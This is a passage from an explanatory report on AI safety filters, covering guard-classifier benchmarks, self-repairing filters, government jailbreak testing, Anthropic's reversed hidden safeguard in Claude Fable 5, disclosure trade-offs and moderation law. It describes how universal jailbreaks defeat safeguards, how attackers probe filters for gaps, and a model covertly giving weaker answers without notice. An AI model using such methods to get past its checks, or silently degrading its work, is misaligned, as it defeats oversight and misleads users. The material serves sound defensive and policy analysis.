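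| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is still very large when only harmful prompts are counted. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. That share was low, and the harmless prompts in the public set raised its accuracy there. So it is too strong to say that every filter got much worse on new attacks, though the two with the best public scores clearly did.

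Young suggests that the filters may have learned the style of public test prompts or been trained on the prompts themselves, but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove this. The new prompts may also simply be harder. Some are debatable as examples of harm. One example in the paper asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want a chatbot to answer. The new set is also small, which gives the results a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and its prompts reflect one study's assumptions about which attacks would succeed.

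Young ran each prompt through each filter once and didn't revise any prompt after a refusal, so the results may understate what an adaptive attacker could do. Young tested only trained models, so the results show brittleness in learned filters but can't show that rules are worse. A keyword list would probably also struggle with harmful requests phrased in ordinary professional language.

Two of the filters also answered some prompts instead of classifying them, which a Boolean rule can't do. NVIDIA's Nemotron filter did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful material that the filter should have blocked. An operator can limit the damage by accepting only a valid label from the filter and never showing users its raw output.

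### What shared signatures show about quick repairs

Supporters of explicit rules can accept that attackers will find gaps but reply that defenders can repair and share rules quickly, as computer security teams do with Snort and YARA rules. These rules, also called signatures, can provide some protection while defenders are still applying patches.

How long a signature stays useful depends on what it matches. If it matches the exact bytes of one malicious file, the attacker can defeat it by changing the file. If it matches something that every attack on a particular software flaw must contain, it can remain useful until owners have patched their software. Antivirus products also watch how programs behave, because lists of known files can't keep up with new variants.

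Harmful language rarely has a feature that every example must contain. A phishing message has to persuade the reader to do something, but attackers can word it in many ways. Security signatures are therefore good evidence that organisations can share fixes quickly, but much weaker evidence that an updated language filter will stop the next variation.

### Filters that update themselves

Researchers have built systems that find and repair a filter's gaps with little human help. Some of these systems edit written policies and others retrain classifiers, so rule-based filters are no longer the only ones that can be repaired quickly.

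| System | What it changes | What starts a repair | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Written policies | A general safety check flags a conversation that the policies missed | 46 minutes for the first set of policies; no time given for repairs |
| AdaptiveGuard | A small part of a classifier | A prompt looks unlike the training data | 0.6 seconds per update, with a median of two updates |
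| SESG | A whole classifier | Staff confirm a new threat | 16 to 24 hours |

Lattice comes closest to editing readable rules automatically. Broadhurst and colleagues gave it 100 labelled conversations. It wrote 23 policies from them, then merged and revised these into six, at a total cost of about $20. To find gaps later, the system compares its policies' results with those of a general-purpose safety check. When only the general check flags a conversation, another model writes variations of it designed to get past the policies, and Lattice then revises the policies.

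On 100 conversations about ethics, Lattice found eight gaps, generated 24 test cases and made five changes. Its F1 score rose from 86% to 93%. Broadhurst and colleagues measured this gain on the same conversations in which the system had found the gaps, so it may be smaller elsewhere. Lattice can't find a harm that both its policies and the general check miss. The researchers leave tests against sophisticated jailbreaks to future work, and they acknowledge that automatic editing raises questions where regulators require an audit trail.

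Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaptiveGuard* that Llama Guard, an existing classifier, caught 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12 to 50 of them when they disguised the prompts in three known ways. Their alternative, AdaptiveGuard, measures how far each prompt lies from its training data and learns from those that lie unusually far away.

The researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on ten known types of attack. It typically reached its best performance on a new type after two updates, while Llama Guard needed four with the same update method. The hardest type took 38 updates. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard still had an F1 of about 85% on ordinary prompts. The test prompts always used the same type of attack as the training prompts, so the experiment shows how quickly the filter learns a type it has seen. No attacker in the experiment responded to the updates by inventing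 a new type.

Updating without human review could also cause problems in real use. AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged about 95% of the attacks and, by the paper's figures, about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were attacks, more than 97% of the flagged prompts would be ordinary. If the filter learned to treat all of them as attacks, it would soon block ordinary prompts. This problem did not arise in the experiment because Yang and colleagues updated the filter only with attacks it had correctly identified.

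### Repair times in a commercial filter

SESG has the best evidence from real use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor used it to update a commercial filter. Staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. The system checks these and keeps the ones most useful for retraining the current filter. After retraining, it releases the new version only if that version reaches an F1 of 95% on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

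The work used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. On one kind of political misinformation, the filter's F1 rose from 22% to 99%. The filter also improved on test sets the researchers built from three published attack methods, which suggests it had learned more than Sangfor's own examples. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, so an independent test would be valuable.

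A rough calculation shows what the faster repairs are worth. Fifteen threats in two months is about one every 96 hours. If they arrived at regular intervals, the share of time with an unrepaired gap would be

*Share of time exposed = repair time ÷ time between new threats*

This gives 17% to 25% for SESG and 42% to 94% for the manual process. Both ranges leave out the time before anyone notices the threat, which may be much longer than the repair time. For instance, SESG's automatic search for new kinds of harm alerts staff only after finding at least 30 similar conversations.

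The comparison by Ming and colleagues also shows the risk of relying on unusual wording to detect threats. They tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. Its detector flagged nothing as unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never updated. SESG has a person confirm threats, partly to make it harder for attackers to feed it misleading examples.

Repaired rules are still easier to review than retrained classifiers. If an operator adds a sentence to a policy, a reviewer can read it and object, whereas SESG's updates consist of a new model and 2,000 to 3,000 new training examples.

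### How much effort it takes to defeat current safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards adaptively and measures how long its experts need to defeat them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The effort required differed between two systems released six months apart. For one, a leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method of getting help with biological misuse. The other took over seven hours and a new method, or about 40 times as much effort.

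AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, additional monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. It found much less progress on harms other than biological misuse. Some monitoring models cover only one kind of harm, and developers can block a subject more strictly if it has few harmless uses. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, so those failures came from missing coverage rather than from attackers adapting.

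More capable models were not reliably safer in a public attack competition, where differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI also warns that a capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. This gap resembles the gap in computing power behind Ball's theorem, but exploiting it doesn't require cryptography.

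Strong safeguards can still fail within hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026), AISI later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

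The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000, whereas $58 was enough for Grok 4.5. However, Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and that OpenAI says it fixed them. FAR.AI and AISI had different budgets and may have faced different versions of the safeguards, so FAR.AI's failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that none existed.

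These figures describe whole products, which combine safety training, filters, account bans and repairs. They show that investment in defence can make attacks much more expensive, but not how much a readable rule or a trained classifier contributes.

### Comparing rules and classifiers under the same attack

Broadhurst and colleagues ran several kinds of filter on the same 652 conversations. The keyword list had an F1 of 48%, Llama Guard 66%, NeMo Guardrails 87% and Lattice 91%. Written policies scored higher than a trained classifier, but the results reveal little about robustness because the set of conversations was fixed. The filters also enforced different policies. Lattice had learned from labelled conversations in the same collection, while Llama Guard applied the categories Meta had trained it on.

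GAVEL compares its filter with a classifier that uses the same kind of activations. This comparison is closer to what an operator would need because both filters covered the same nine kinds of misuse, but the attackers didn't adapt to either filter.

A direct comparison of rules and classifiers would use the same written policy and the same protected model for both. One team would turn the policy into explicit rules, and another would use it to train a classifier. The teams would have equal budgets, and their filters would have the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic. The organisers would then randomly assign attackers to the two filters and record how long each attacker took to succeed and how many of the forbidden requests they got past the filter.

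After each successful attack, both teams would repair their filters and the attackers would try again. Without these repeated rounds, the experiment would not test the advantage that supporters of rules consider most important. The organisers should also measure false alarms after every repair, because a team could otherwise win by blocking more harmless requests.

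## Whether publishing the rules helps auditors more than attackers

Attackers can also read anything an operator publishes for auditors, and can use it to plan their next attempt. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on which part of the filter the operator publishes and what attackers could have learned without it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The best-known argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they publish their designs so that other experts can find faults before anyone relies on them.

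Part of this reasoning applies to filters. Files leak, staff take what they know to other jobs, and attackers can work out rules by testing inputs. Rando and colleagues needed about a minute of computing to recover Stable Diffusion's hidden list of blocked concepts. An operator who relies on secrecy may lose it without noticing, and gets no outside review in the meantime.

The analogy with ciphers fails because a filter has no key. Someone who knows every detail of a good cipher still faces too many possible keys to try them all. The bank's list of twenty phishing phrases was its whole defence, so anyone who had the list could immediately write messages that avoided those phrases. A secret threshold is a poor substitute for a key, because a message that scores 0.1 gets through whether the operator sets the threshold at 0.8 or 0.6.

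Critics of publication therefore object that the filter's decision boundary, the line between what it blocks and what it allows, is exactly what an attacker needs. With a complete copy of the filter, the attacker can look for gaps in private. Suppose 1 in 10,000 rewordings of a harmful request gets through. An attacker who tries 30,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one:

*1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

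With the published rules, an attacker could make these attempts on their own computer, where nobody would notice. Keeping the rules secret would leave the gap in the filter, but attackers would have to search for it on the operator's service, where the operator can see their requests. The filter would block about 10,000 requests, on average, before one succeeded, and the operator could close the account long before then.

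This objection applies more to a filter's working parts than to its written policy. A scammer who reads "Do not write messages that impersonate an organisation to obtain passwords" learns almost nothing. GAVEL's tax rule helps a scammer more, because it shows that the filter looks for threats.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 was about a different kind of secrecy. A company had announced a safeguard but hid when it was active. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the user saw the conversation switch to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

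Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models differently, including requests for help designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. The rest of the passage, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), lists possible methods, such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's activations. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

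Anyone who read page 13 of the system card could learn that the safeguard existed, but a developer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard had weakened it or the model had made a mistake.

Researchers objected at once. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect said that developers wouldn't know whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, and that firms that evaluate models for others might unknowingly test a weakened one.

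Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. It apologised and told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. The revised *System Card* (2026) records the change. The original text had ruled out secret rerouting to a weaker model, although some news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, described the hidden version that way.

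In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, Anthropic also cited national security, saying it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in frontier chips and models.

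Mowshowitz explains that a visible switch gives attackers an "oracle" they can probe to find out which requests trigger the classifier. To make up for this, the company has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. He still thinks the hidden safeguard was worse. In his illustration, a visible safeguard that affects 0.3% of requests does less damage than a hidden one that affects 0.03%, because a hidden one makes many more users distrust their answers.

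Hidden enforcement also prevented outsiders from checking Anthropic's estimate. Mowshowitz noticed many confident claims online that the true rate was above 0.03%, but users received no notices that they could count. The visible biology safeguard was much easier to check. When a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", he saw the model switch and could report an obvious false alarm. The same question soon got a normal answer.

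Anthropic has since made probing more expensive. According to its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it tries to disrupt coordinated attacks by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered. The charge applies only to biology, frontier model development and distillation (using a model's answers to train another), where Anthropic says false positives are rarest. Users whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake in these areas also pay.

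The Fable 5 safeguards were classifiers, so the dispute is evidence about making enforcement visible, not about publishing explicit rules. Anthropic had named the restricted subjects, but users could not have predicted from them that a question about protein would trigger the filter.

### What an operator can disclose

An operator doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

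| What the operator discloses | Benefit to auditors and users | Benefit to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Auditors can look for omissions and vague terms, and users know what to avoid | Small, unless the text names the signals that the filter looks for |
| Exact rules, thresholds and detectors | Auditors can reproduce decisions and test changes | Large, because they can search for gaps in private |
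| Notice and reasons for each decision | Users can object, and outsiders can collect mistakes | Feedback on each attempt |
| Error rates | Buyers and regulators can compare filters | Small for overall rates, but larger for a breakdown that shows weak spots |

The operator can also decide how detailed a reason to give. An attacker who gets a bare notice learns only that the attempt failed. Naming the rule narrows down the cause, and highlighting the words that triggered it shows the attacker what to change. An operator could therefore tell the user which rule applied but show the highlighted words only to staff who handle appeals.

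How much detail to publish also depends on who is likely to read it. Most members of a forum want to follow its rules, so a precise explanation prevents further violations. But few people have a legitimate need to know exactly how close a question can come to weapons production before a filter blocks it.

### Error rates for child-safety classifiers

Published error rates are especially useful when buyers can't easily test a filter themselves. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are an extreme case, because possessing the images needed for a test is illegal in most circumstances. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) calls for suppliers to publish model cards for these classifiers. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, performance and limitations.

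Some of these classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and may miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. François and colleagues report that engineers usually can't find out which method a product uses or how its error rates vary with skin tone, gender and age. As a result, organisations set thresholds badly or abandon the tools. The market has few suppliers, so they face little competitive pressure to disclose more.

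OpenAI announced a new CSAM image classifier on 16 November 2026 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026) and published some performance figures for it. The classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first figure, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.92 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52).

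Human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags on production images as previously unknown CSAM, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If that rate also applies to the comparison with the old system, the effect on reviewers would be:

| | Images flagged | Abusive | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 100 | 37 | 63 |
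| New classifier | 52 | 37 | 15 |

Reviewers would therefore see about three-quarters fewer wrongly flagged images. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* put the reduction in false flags at 48%, but that seems to be the reduction in all flagged images.

These figures don't include the share of all abusive images that the classifier catches. If the old system missed half of them, the new one misses about half too. The figures also don't show whether the classifier misses some kinds of image more often than others, which François and colleagues most want buyers to know. They argue that an organisation that knows about a weakness can send the affected images to human reviewers. But offenders could exploit the same information, so a detailed breakdown may be better suited to vetted buyers than to the public.

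OpenAI already restricts the classifier itself to vetted organisations and won't offer it to individual developers who aren't trained to review such material. This also makes it harder for offenders to test how the classifier scores images.

### Working out the rules from past decisions

Outsiders can sometimes infer a moderator's unpublished rules. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tried this with Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, under its own rules. They collected comments, mostly from 2016, from 97 subreddits and balanced the sample so that half were comments moderators had removed. They then trained a separate model for each subreddit.

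To find out which phrases mattered, the researchers split each training comment into two pieces, had the model score each piece separately, and added the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment:

*Probability of removal = softmax(scores for piece 1 + scores for piece 2)*

Some pieces of text were only a word or two long, so the model learned to score short phrases. The researchers then scored a large vocabulary for each subreddit and produced a table of the phrases that best predicted removal.

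| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier trained on each subreddit's decisions | 0.81 |
| Split-comment model, using the whole comment | 0.80 |
| Split-comment model, using only three-word phrases | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, given the official rules | 0.68 |

On average, the official rules didn't help ChatGPT predict what moderators would remove. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed the question from whether moderators would delete the comment to whether the rules prohibited it. Rules did help in some communities. On r/Games, they raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.57 to 0.70, though the classifier trained on past decisions reached 0.85. One reason for the gap may be that moderators there had often removed criticism of game companies, which the general rules on civility and quality didn't clearly forbid. Kim and colleagues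 found this pattern in the removals, and the phrase table shows that names of games and companies predicted removal.

However, a phrase that predicts removal isn't necessarily the reason for it. When the researchers tested 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator, 16 of 60 models flagged every one. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod". This sounds like a ban on the word, but moderators typically remove only about 5% of all comments, not half. If the 90% comes from the balanced data, as it appears to, the corresponding rate in normal traffic would be

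*(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.9) ≈ 0.32, or 32%*

The factors 0.1 and 1.9 correct for the balanced data having too many removed comments and too few kept ones. A removal rate of 32% is still more than six times the average, but most comments that mentioned moderators would have stayed up. The models also couldn't see the earlier comments in a discussion, which often affect moderators' decisions.

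An auditor who can send messages to a filter can test it directly instead of relying on past decisions. Attackers can do the same, and their task is easier because they need only one gap, while an auditor needs enough cases to describe the filter's general behaviour. Half of the Reddit models had more than about 18,000 training comments. Keeping the rules secret may therefore hinder auditors more than attackers when both must probe the filter from outside. Account bans and charges for blocked requests also affect independent auditors unless the operator exempts them.

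### What the law requires

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes a user's post must normally tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to appeal. The article exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform doesn't have to give spammers feedback on every blocked message.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires providers, except most small ones, to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible error rate. The largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, which could expose a filter that works in English but not in Maltese. An error rate based on successful appeals can still mislead, because it counts posts that the platform wrongly removed but not harmful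 posts that it missed.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish exact rules or thresholds. Article 17 concerns content that users provide, so it may not cover a chatbot's refusal to answer.

Article 37 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The auditors can then check whether the published figures are true. In the Fable 5 case, an auditor with similar access could have counted the affected requests and examined a sample for false positives.

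Rules for frontier AI developers have been less strict about audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier California bill would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, calls for independent external evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

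California's law also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Developers must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Confidential access for auditors

An operator can publish its policy, notify users of decisions and report overall error rates, while showing the exact rules, thresholds and detectors only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. Anthropic's outside testing of the cyber safeguards on its new model worked partly this way. According to Mowshowitz, AISI needed a few hours to bypass the safeguards for a single request and two days to extend the attack to longer tasks. The public learned how much effort the attack took without learning how to repeat it.

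This arrangement requires the public to trust the auditor, who may depend on the operator for access or payment. Auditors also can't publish all the evidence behind their conclusions, so other experts can't fully check their work. Auditors would be less dependent if they had a legal right of access and the operator didn't control who was chosen, but other experts still couldn't see the unpublished evidence.

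A confidential audit can also go out of date quickly, because the operator may change a threshold the next day. To make such changes visible, the operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its rules and settings, a short code that changes whenever they do. With suitable precautions, the code wouldn't reveal the rules or settings themselves. The auditor could see whether they had changed since the audit, but would still have to sample decisions to confirm that the filter was using the approved version.

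If a filter refuses a student's harmless chemistry question, the student needs to know that a filter intervened, which rule or category it applied, and where to appeal in order to challenge the decision. Giving auditors confidential access to the rules doesn't give the student this information.
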